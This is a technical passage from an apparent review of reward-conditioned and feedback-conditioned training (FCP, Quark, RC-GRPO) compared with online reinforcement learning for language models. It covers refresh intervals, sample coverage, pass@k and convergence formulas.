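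The next table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges.

| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
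| DPO, 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, 5 | not run | not run | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline training achieved roughly half of the fully online gain on three of the four tests, and over 40% on Arena-Hard. For mathematics, refreshing the sampling model every 100 updates recovered the rest of the gain. The standard errors on Math500 are a little over one point, so the differences among the refreshed runs on that test are not meaningful.

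Delay hurt instruction following more. Training became unstable with 100 updates between refreshes. These runs used only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them once. The Arena-Hard score was 49.8 with a refresh every 5 updates and 43.0 with one every 10, although AlpacaEval scores showed no such drop. The acceptable delay therefore seems to depend on the task and the training settings.

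A semi-online schedule also saves time. The generating model's weights don't change between refreshes, so many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest update. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, because generating responses with them takes a lot of compute.

Reward conditioning probably tolerates delay between sampling rounds at least as well as DPO, because its labels stay true however old the responses are. In both methods, old samples lose value mainly because they show mistakes the model no longer makes and miss the ones it makes now. But this is an argument by analogy, and we can't use the DPO results to determine the right interval for a reward-conditioned model.

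The number of updates is also a crude measure of delay, because batch sizes differ so much. Quark trains on 64,000 examples between refreshes, Rewards-in-Context on 32,000 and FCP on about 8,000. Quark's results kept improving with more frequent rounds, up to the highest frequency Lu and colleagues tried, so 64,000 may still be too many. Researchers might do better to refresh the data once the model has moved a certain distance from the version that generated it, which they could measure by KL divergence.

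Fresh samples can also keep the scorer accurate. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) replaces an expensive expert model with a reward model that is cheaper to run. Every few hundred steps, the current policy writes new responses, the expert grades them, and the reward model trains on those grades before policy training continues. Results changed little across reasonable intervals between grading rounds. New rounds serve a different purpose in FCP, where the scorer, GPT-5-nano, never changes, but a conditional model with a learned scorer might need them for both purposes.

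### Does it help that judging is easier than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the 2026 ICLR conference, offers an explanation for why online training tends to beat offline training. It deals with human preference data. In standard RLHF, researchers fit the reward model $r$ so that the probability of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

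and then train the policy against it, while DPO fits the policy to the comparisons directly.

In theory, training a reward model first should not improve the policy. If we ignore the reference model and reward the policy for keeping its output varied, the best policy for $r$ gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The logarithm of that probability is $r(y)$ plus a constant, which cancels when we subtract one response's value from the other's, so we could put the policy's own log-probability into the formula in place of $r$. The paper proves that if the policy and the reward model can represent the same functions, training through a reward model and training directly on the human comparisons produce the same policy. The reward model contains no information beyond those comparisons, and sampling from the policy can't add any.

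Experiments on summarising Reddit posts contradict this ideal result. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person, for models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on ranked samples from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
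| DPO on ranked samples from the DPO-trained model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the last two rows, a model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as ordinary DPO. The paper calls both rows online, but the first is offline by this report's definition, because the supervised model wrote all the samples before DPO training began. That offline run beat ordinary DPO by about six points. Sampling from the resulting model and training it further raised the smaller model's score by 3.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.4. These results are therefore better evidence for using a separate reward model than for repeated sampling.

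The paper's explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, so learning one takes fewer human comparisons. Training against a simple reward model then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies. In support of this, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was almost as good as a 6.9-billion-parameter one at picking the best of several summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

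The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and two experiments tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which take little planning to write. Sampling from the DPO-trained model and training again raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would need to know that summary, and anything that knew it could easily write it out. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352. The paper also reports evidence against five other explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation, although these may still contribute.

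This account doesn't transfer directly to conditional training. In the summary experiments, ordinary DPO never had access to the judge. In FCP and Quark, the same scorer labels the data in both the offline and online stages, so training benefits from a judge from the start. The claim that sampling adds no information doesn't hold for these methods either, because the scorer is an outside source. Each new verdict from GPT-5-nano, which has the correct answer in its prompt, adds information that the earlier records did not contain.

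A weaker version of the argument may still apply. A reward-conditioned model has to predict whether a response will score well while still writing it, whereas the scorer has an easier task because it scores the complete response. Each new round scores responses from the current model and so shows where its predictions are wrong. If this is right, new rounds should help most on tasks where answers are easy to check but hard to write.

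The available results fit this prediction only loosely. Online rounds accounted for about 85% of FCP's gain on mathematics and about 30% of Quark's reduction in toxicity, which fits because harmless text is much easier to write than a correct solution. But they accounted for only 47% of FCP's gain on general reasoning, where the questions also had reference answers. These comparisons mix different models, measures and amounts of data. A direct test could repeat the two-word experiment with conditional models, giving the offline and online versions the same number of scored samples. If the prediction is right, the advantage of new rounds should shrink when the summaries are short.

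### Later uses of written feedback

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups FCP with other methods that keep the full text of feedback during training. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that FCP, unlike the paper's own method, does not use criticism to work out which parts of an answer caused it to fail. FCP treats feedback as a goal, so it trains on a failed answer as a good example of how to earn criticism.

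Two other papers combine written feedback with RL. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a model writes a draft, receives feedback, and writes a second version with the feedback in its input. GRPO then trains the model on both versions. After training, the model needs no feedback in its prompt, whereas an FCP model always needs a favourable review there. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) adds a second loss to ordinary RL that trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer. This resembles the critique fine-tuning that did badly in the FCP experiments, except that RL supplies the main training signal. Because both methods also use RL, their results can't isolate the effect of repeated conditioning.

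## Can repeated sampling reach behaviours the model rarely shows?

Repeated sampling can make a rare response common once it has been sampled and scored well. Until then, progress depends on the model generalising from related responses. This is consistent with recent RL experiments, in which training with a pass-or-fail reward mostly helped models that already succeeded occasionally, in one case about once in 20,000 attempts.

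### The odds of finding a rare response

If a model gives a response probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A response with probability 0.001 has a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples and a 63% chance in 1,000 samples. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, one exact round of conditioning raised the probability of C from 0.1% to 0.71%. At 0.71%, 100 samples have a 51% chance of including C at least once. Further exact rounds would raise the probability of C to 2.9%, 7.0% and 13.7%, and after the seventh round the model would write C more than half the time.

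However, an exact round takes account of every possible response, including those nobody has sampled, while a real round learns only from its sample. Nine times out of ten, the first 100 samples contain no C. A learner that copied the frequencies in its data would then set C's probability to zero, and later rounds could never bring it back. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with a single yes-or-no event. If the event has probability $p$ and the dataset has no more than $1/p$ records, the chance that the event is missing from the data is about 37% or more. If it is missing, maximum likelihood estimates its probability as zero.

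A neural network rarely reduces a response's probability all the way to zero, because it uses the same parameters for every response. If response C starts with the same step as response B, training on B may make C more likely too. But if C looks more like the failed responses, training may make it even rarer.

Repeated sampling is more likely to find a rare habit that appears across many prompts than a rare solution to one problem. Quark sampled one response to each of 85,000 prompts per round. A habit with probability 0.001 on every prompt would appear about 85 times in a round, which may be enough to learn from. But a solution with probability 0.001 on one problem would have only a 1.7% chance of appearing among that problem's 17 responses over the whole run, unless training on other problems made it more likely.

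### Sampling with the best label

Quark and FCP both search for better responses by asking the model for the best ones. FCP reached its peak accuracy on mathematics within about 30 rounds of 2,048 problems, or roughly 61,000 in all. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* describes a dataset of 251,000 problems. If the rounds drew on the whole dataset, most problems came up once or not at all, so the model had little chance to find a rare solution, learn it and use it when the same problem came back. Most of its improvement must then have come from generalising across problems.

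Sampling with the best label also concentrates the search on responses the model already associates with success. If the model wrongly associates C with failure, the best label makes C less likely, so the loop gets fewer chances to correct the mistake. Sampling with other labels would broaden the search, but it lowers quality, as it did in Quark's random-token run.

### Varying the label within a group

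Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use varied reward tokens for a different purpose, to give GRPO groups of attempts with mixed results. They train models to call software tools over several steps in simulated environments, such as a file system. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the environment in the right state and includes every required call with the right parameters, and 0 otherwise. For example, a model asked to archive a report and delete a log file earns 0 if it does both but then recreates the log file.

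GRPO learns only from groups in which some attempts do better than others. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, all five attempts in a group get the same reward with probability $p^5 + (1-p)^5$. That is 6% when $p$ is 0.5 but 77% when $p$ is 0.95. Zhong and colleagues argue that supervised training on expert solutions makes a model too consistent, so that many groups teach it nothing. Their method has two stages:

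1. The model trains on 720 expert solutions labelled with a high-reward token and 720 failed attempts labelled with a low-reward token.
2. GRPO samples five attempts at each task, picking one of the two tokens at random for each attempt. It then updates the model using the rewards that the attempts actually earned.

Write $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$ for the average rewards under the high and low tokens. With groups of size $G$ and a probability $p_h$ of picking the high token, Zhong and colleagues prove that the expected variance of the rewards in a group is at least

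$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p_h(1-p_h)(\mu_h-\mu_l)^2.$$

With five attempts, equal use of the tokens, and success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this lower limit is 0.128. A model that always succeeds would have a variance of zero.

The guarantee does not help when successes are rare under both tokens, because $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$ are then almost equal. Suppose the high token leads to a success once in 1,000 attempts and the low token never does. A group that uses only the high token contains a success 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a group with random tokens. Random tokens create contrast by adding failures, so they are useful mainly when the model already succeeds often.

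Even then, the extra contrast may carry little information. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,r)}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x,r)\right] = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x,r) = 0.$$

Adding low-token failures to a group lowers its mean reward, which raises the advantage of every high-token attempt by the same amount. Apart from the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, that shift averages out to zero. It doesn't help distinguish better high-token attempts from worse ones.

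The next table gives the share of 80 test tasks that each model completed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 11.25% | 0.00% |
| Expert solutions, then GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Expert solutions, then GRPO with random tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Labelled successes and failures, then GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Labelled successes and failures, then GRPO with random tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

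Most of the improvement over the usual method came from training on labelled successes and failures. Random tokens added another 11.25 points for Qwen and 2.5 points for LLaMA, or nine tasks and two tasks respectively. If we treat the two Qwen results as independent, the standard error of their difference is about six points. Without the labelled first stage, random tokens gave no benefit, as expected of tokens with no learned meaning.

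The runs also differed in other ways that could account for some of the gains. The labelled first stage made five passes over 1,440 examples, while ordinary supervised training made two passes over 720, so the labelled version had five times as many updates. The RL stage used a batch size of 256 with random tokens, compared with 64 in the listed settings for standard GRPO.

Zhong and colleagues argue that their method does more than add randomness, because entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) fell from 0.079 to 0.037 in their best Qwen run while reward rose. They also report the gap between the largest and smallest advantage in a group, which was 3.58 in that run and 3.46 without random tokens. But a group of five pass-or-fail rewards can't have a gap above 2.5, so these figures seem to combine several groups. The gap is also a poor guide to accuracy,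 since the run with random tokens but no labelled first stage had a gap of 3.51 and completed only 46.25% of the tasks.

The best Qwen model beat every commercial model in the comparison, the best of which scored 61.25%. However, the commercial models had no comparable training on the benchmark's tasks, and Qwen's expert solutions came from the benchmark's own answers. The experiment therefore tests how well RL builds on known solutions and gives little evidence of how well it finds unknown ones.

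FCP also tested varied requests. Its standard setup used the same favourable review for all four attempts at a problem. Using a different favourable review for each attempt lowered average accuracy on mathematics from 35.3% to 34.1%, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Recombining what the model has learned

A model might also reach a rare response by combining properties it has seen separately. Luo and colleagues argued that a model could learn to do this from mixed reviews, even when reviews with no criticism are rare.

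We can write the idea as a formula. Suppose a review makes two judgments, $a$ (the answer is correct) and $b$ (it is concise), which are independent given the response. Then

$$p(y\mid x,a,b) \propto \mu(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)\,P(b\mid x,y).$$

If the model learned the two judgments from separate examples and combined them in this way, it could meet a request for both. Maximum-likelihood training does not guarantee this when the two judgments never occur together in the data.

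FCP's experiments show that the model can follow requests for particular properties. When the review mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when the review was fully positive. When the review described a correct but verbose answer, answers were about a fifth longer. But these reviews came from the pool collected in the offline stage, so the model wasn't combining properties in a new way.

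The properties also may not combine freely. The review that mentioned code also called the answer correct and clear, yet accuracy fell to 53.9%, below the original model's 63.8%. Good answers weren't rare in the training data, because the offline stage kept one right and one wrong answer to each problem. Offline FCP didn't beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as it should have if mixed reviews had taught the model much about writing better answers.

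A proper test would remove every example that has both properties, train on the rest, and then ask the model for both. None of the main FCP experiments does this, so recombination is plausible but has no direct evidence.

### Does RL create abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Researchers who study RL for reasoning disagree about a similar question. Some think that RL mostly makes a model produce solutions it could already find occasionally, while others think it can teach new ones. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate for one problem is

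$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

RL can raise a model's pass@$k$ at $k=1$ but lower it at large $k$. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before RL. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern in real models. RL-trained models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers, and six popular RL algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could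 add new ways of reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is a limit of the standard training procedure. The model never solves the problems that most require new reasoning, so those problems provide no reward to learn from. The paper proposes a curriculum to overcome this. It counts RL as extending a model's abilities if the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

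Pass@k can overstate or understate what a model can solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Researchers therefore also check whether the reasoning behind a sample of correct answers is valid. Conversely, 64 failures in a row on one problem are compatible with a true success rate as high as 4.6%, so a problem that looks newly solvable may have been solvable before, but less often.

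### Changing the starting probability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of rarity directly by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was essentially pass-or-fail. The table shows how often each unmodified model produced the quotation before and after RL, over 10,000 samples.

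| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These models differ in more than their starting probability, so Clay and colleagues also changed that probability by fine-tuning. When they trained the models to produce the quotation more often, RL then brought all four above 92%. When they trained the models to avoid it, none produced it after RL.

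When the reward instead gave partial credit based on edit distance (the number of character changes needed to reach the target), Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation almost half the time. The researchers then tried one AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, and a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%.

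Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviours that the base model almost never shows, provided that the reward is detailed and accurate enough. The AIME result supports this less than it appears to, because the solution wasn't especially rare. With a probability of 3.9%, it had a 98% chance of appearing in 100 samples. Qwen2-7B started with a similar probability of producing the quotation and learned it almost perfectly from a pass-or-fail reward. The detailed reward also specified which steps belong in a correct solution, so much of the new information came from the people who wrote the reward.

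Partial credit also had limits. After Clay and colleagues trained the model to avoid the correct AIME answer, its average reward under the detailed scheme rose to about 0.6, but the model never gave the correct answer.

### When the model knows the parts but not the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The tasks used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 47102 into 71024 and then 01024. Each problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program checked every step.

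Qu trained small models on each operation separately, then gave some of them 100 or 300 examples of the operations combined. All the models then went through the same GRPO training. The table shows results on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each. Scores after RL are averaged over three runs.

| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
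|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.064 | 0.452 | 0.180 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 0.751 | 0.988 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 0.548 | 0.979 | 0.633 | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 0.960 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Without combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B performed each operation perfectly when tested separately but never solved a combined problem, and RL didn't help. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave the same result. Gemma also solved none of the test problems before RL, but after RL it solved nearly half of them on the first attempt.

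The difference seems to lie in Gemma's results on the training problems. Before RL, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is one success in about 21,000 attempts. This is only one model, and Qu found the successes by looking back through the logs, but it suggests that very few successes can be enough to start learning. It also shows that a model can fail on test problems and still earn reward on the training problems.

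With 100 combined examples, RL raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 from 0.180 to 0.482. The model therefore solved many problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts before RL. A narrow version of the claim that RL only improves reliability wouldn't predict this. With 300 examples, pass@64 was already high before RL, so RL mainly helped the model succeed more often on the first attempt.

Qu argues that the two sides of the dispute have been studying models in different states. If a model already produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If it has the necessary skills but hardly ever combines them correctly, RL can teach the combination once a few attempts succeed. If it lacks one of the skills, it probably needs other training first. This account fits the results, though they come from small models on an artificial task. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show whether measuring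 the separate skills predicts the effect of RL better than measuring complete solutions alone.

### Coverage theory for language models

*The Coverage Principle* gives a more general way to measure how far a model is from the responses we want. For a good policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it defines the coverage profile as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

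This is the share of the good policy's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write, so lower is better. In the A/B/C example, the best policy always writes C. The model is 1,000 times less likely to write C before any conditioning and about 140 times less likely after one exact round.

These ratios indicate how many samples we need. Chen, Huang and colleagues analyse best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, without further training. They prove that its shortfall from the good policy matches the coverage profile up to constant factors. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is probably necessary and that the relationship is less well understood.

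Their measure averages over prompts, unlike the return-coverage bound, so it can hide a few hard problems that the model has no realistic chance of solving.

Training loss is an unreliable guide to coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)},$$

but the bound can be very loose, because the KL divergence of a whole response tends to grow with its length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They also show that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage of its training distribution without this dependence on length. That is encouraging for reward conditioning, which also uses maximum likelihood, but good responses must first be reasonably common in the training distribution. A round whose samples contain no successes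 doesn't meet that condition.

### Keeping rare choices available

A rare but useful choice can also disappear during training. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO suppressed unlikely uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. A general bonus for randomness also encouraged irrelevant words, and performance collapsed even sooner.

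Their remedy ignores any token with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely token. If the most likely token has probability 0.6, the cut-off is 0.012, so "wait" at 0.02 would be kept and an irrelevant word at 0.001 would be ignored. A KL penalty then protects the kept tokens that have unusually low probability and appear in below-average answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.17%, 2.66 points above the best earlier method.

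Quark's KL penalty offers some of the same protection because it mixes a little of the original model back in at every token. But in the ideal case worked out earlier, a line of reasoning that depends on three tokens absent from the best-labelled responses keeps only about 0.01% of its original probability.

### What a conditional loop needs to get started

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO learns nothing from it, and a reward-conditioned model learns only what failed attempts look like. Both methods therefore need either a first success on the problem or useful generalisation from other problems. Before the first training round, researchers could measure pass@k on the training problems, with the model conditioned on the highest-reward label, to see how many it solves at least once in k attempts.

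A graded score may help with problems that repeated sampling doesn't solve. Quark would give its best label to the closest wrong answers, and later rounds could improve on them, much as Clay and colleagues' models learned from edit distance. A few complete solutions from another source may also be enough. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples combining two operations made learning possible for Qwen3-1.7B when it could already perform both. When it had been trained on only one of them, 100 examples had no effect, but 300 allowed RL to raise pass@1 from 0.003 to 0.172.

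The Quark and FCP studies don't report pass@k before and after the online rounds, and FCP's tests used greedy decoding, which leaves out the model's rarer answers. So we don't know whether the online rounds let the model solve new problems or just made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. To find out, researchers could give the model the same large number of attempts before and after the online rounds and check the reasoning behind any newly correct answers.

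## When does repeated conditional training become reinforcement learning?

Repeated conditional training is exactly equivalent to RL in two extreme cases. If the model fits every round perfectly, repeated rounds lead to the solution of an RL problem whose KL penalty weakens with each round. If researchers instead collect fresh samples for every update, training on the top-labelled ones is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992. Quark and FCP fall between these extremes. Unlike PPO and GRPO, neither directly lowers the probability of bad responses, though it is unclear how much this hurts their performance.

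### Many exact rounds

As with FCP's online rounds, each exact round of success conditioning multiplies the probability of a response $y$ by its chance of success $s(y)$ and rescales. If each new model supplies all the data for the next round, then after $k$ rounds,

$$p_k(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,s(y)^k}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,s(y')^k}.$$

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) derives this formula for a single choice. The formula holds if the request never changes, each response keeps the same chance of success, and training fits the data exactly.

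In the A/B/C example, where one round raised the success rate from 0.14 to 0.25, further rounds have these effects:

| Rounds | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.712 | 0.029 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.867 | 0.070 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.850 | 0.137 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.754 | 0.244 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.000 | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.78 |
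| 10 | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.912 | 0.96 |

The fourth round adds only five points because nearly all the responses are already B, and conditioning needs variation in success rates. Gains pick up again once C becomes common. Stopping the loop when progress slowed would leave a model that mostly writes B.

To see the connection with RL, consider a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log s(y)] - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0).$$

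Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

$$\frac{1}{k}\Big[\log \sum_{y} p_0(y)\,s(y)^k - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_k)\Big].$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is optimal when $\pi = p_k$. So $k$ exact rounds solve an RL problem with reward $\log s$ and a KL coefficient of $1/k$, which is 0.1 after ten rounds. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* proves the case $k=1$.

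The logarithm makes this different from ordinary RL, which would use $s$ itself as the reward. With $\log s$, raising a response's success rate from 1% to 10% increases the reward as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, and a response that never succeeds has a reward of minus infinity. The ordinary RL solution with KL coefficient $\beta$ is proportional to $p_0(y)\exp(s(y)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.72$, C's odds against B double, just as they do in one round of conditioning. But A keeps a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.64, because the difference between 10% and 50% success matters less under $s$ than under $\log s$. With many rounds or a very small $\beta$, both solutions choose C almost every time.

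### When each response always gets the same verdict

If $s(y)$ is always 0 or 1, then $s(y)^k = s(y)$, so exact rounds after the first change nothing. Later rounds can only make up for limited samples and imperfect training.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* also proves that this final conditioned model maximises the success rate with no KL penalty. Any other model that always succeeds also maximises it, including one that repeats a single correct answer. Of these models, the conditioned model has the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$ from the original because it preserves the original relative probabilities of correct answers.

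The formula for many rounds can still describe real training with a perfect verifier. A network may learn to choose better approaches without carrying them out more reliably. In that case, each approach has a success rate between 0 and 1, so we can treat approaches as the responses in the formula, and every round makes the better ones more common. This may partly explain why FCP gained so much from its online rounds on mathematics, but no experiment has tested this.

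### Keeping the best fifth each time

Another exact result covers graded scores like those in Quark. Suppose the scores have no noise or ties, and each round trains the model on the best $1/K$ of its latest responses to a prompt. After one exact round, the model writes only responses from the best $1/K$ of its original distribution. The best $1/K$ of those is the best $1/K^2$ of the original, and $n$ rounds reach the best $K^{-n}$. Every remaining response is now $K^n$ times as likely as it was at the start, so

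$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p_0) = n\ln K.$$

With $K=5$ and a separate cut-off for every prompt, each round adds 1.6 to the divergence. If all prompts share one cut-off, as in Quark, the model has to move further on prompts where high scores are rare, and $n\ln K$ is then the minimum divergence averaged over prompts.

Repeated rounds could save many samples. To collect 1,000 responses from the best 1 in 3,125, researchers would need to draw about 3.1 million from the original model. Five rounds with $K=5$ reach the same level with 5,000 samples each, or 25,000 in total. This saving is possible only if the model generalises. A model that only memorised its 1,000 training examples would keep producing them, and no later round could improve on the best of them.

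### One update at a time

Now suppose that researchers collect fresh responses before every update. They draw each response $y$ with the top token $r_K$ in the input, and set $b(y)=1$ if it lands in the top bin and 0 if it doesn't. Only the responses that land there train the model under $r_K$. With the bin's cut-off fixed, their average contribution to the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,r_K)}\left[b(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x,r_K)\right] = \nabla \sum_y b(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid x,r_K).$$

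The left-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient for a reward of 1 in the top bin and 0 elsewhere. The sum on the right is the probability that the model's output falls in the top bin when the model is given the top token, so each update moves the parameters in the direction that raises this probability fastest.

Russo proves the corresponding identity for success conditioning. His training loss averages over successful responses only, so its gradient equals the REINFORCE gradient divided by the success rate. At a success rate of 2%, the gradient is 50 times as large but points in the same direction, so a smaller step size cancels the difference.

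The identity applies only to the first update after sampling. By the second update, the model has changed, but the responses still come from its earlier version. A policy-gradient method would have to correct for this mismatch, as PPO does with its probability ratios. Russo argues that success conditioning needs no such correction because the successful responses define a fixed target, the old model conditioned on success, and further updates move the new model closer to it. Reusing responses in this way is useful because generating and scoring new ones often takes far more resources than extra training on existing ones.

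The method is REINFORCE if it makes one update per round, and it follows the formula for many exact rounds if it makes enough updates to fit the target fully. FCP made four updates per round in its main mathematics run, and Quark made 500.

Responses that miss the top bin train the model under lower labels, a step with no counterpart in REINFORCE. If the network ignored its labels, the updates from all the fresh responses would cancel out on average, because the mean of $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a model's own samples is zero. The loop can therefore improve the model only if the network learns to treat the labels differently. In FCP, the review a response receives almost never matches the exact wording of the review requested in its prompt, so the training resembles REINFORCE only to the extent that the model treats all favourable reviews alike.

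### How Quark departs from these results

The data pool causes the largest departure. Both results for exact rounds assume that all the data comes from the latest model, whereas Lu and colleagues keep every sample. If the A/B/C loop kept every sample, its success rate would be 0.48 instead of 0.62 after five exact rounds, and 0.56 instead of 0.96 after ten.

We can work out the effect on Quark's quantiles too. Suppose that after $n$ exact rounds the top label stands for the best $1/a_n$ of the original model's responses, with $a_0=1$. In round $n$, the pool contains $n$ equal batches, one from the original model and one from the model after each earlier round. A fraction $a_j/a_n$ of batch $j$ lies above the new cut-off. These fractions have to average $1/K$, because the top label covers exactly that share of the pool. Solving for $a_n$ gives

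$$a_{n+1} = a_n\,\frac{n+K}{n+1}.$$

With $K=5$, the top label marks the best 1 in 5 after the first round, then the best 1 in 15, 1 in 35 and 1 in 70 after the next three. If each round used only fresh data, it would mark the best 1 in 5, 25, 125 and 625. After 16 rounds, it marks the best 1 in 4,845, compared with 1 in 150 billion using only fresh data.

If the original model had written all of the roughly 1.4 million responses in Quark's toxicity run, about 290 of them would have been in the best 1 in 4,845. So even in the ideal case, Quark's selection is no stricter than fine labels could achieve on an offline dataset of the same size. But the online loop would have far more than 290 examples under its top label, which should make that label easier to learn.

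The moving cut-offs cause a different problem. Exact selection from the latest batch needs a cut-off that rises, but a moving cut-off gives REINFORCE a new reward every round. Quark therefore has no single objective that all its updates improve. Landing in the top bin is also only a proxy for a high average score. For a single choice, Russo shows that

$$\frac{\text{gain in score from the proxy}}{\text{gain in score from faithful labels}} = \frac{\mathrm{CV}(\text{proxy success})}{\mathrm{CV}(\text{score})}\times\text{correlation}.$$

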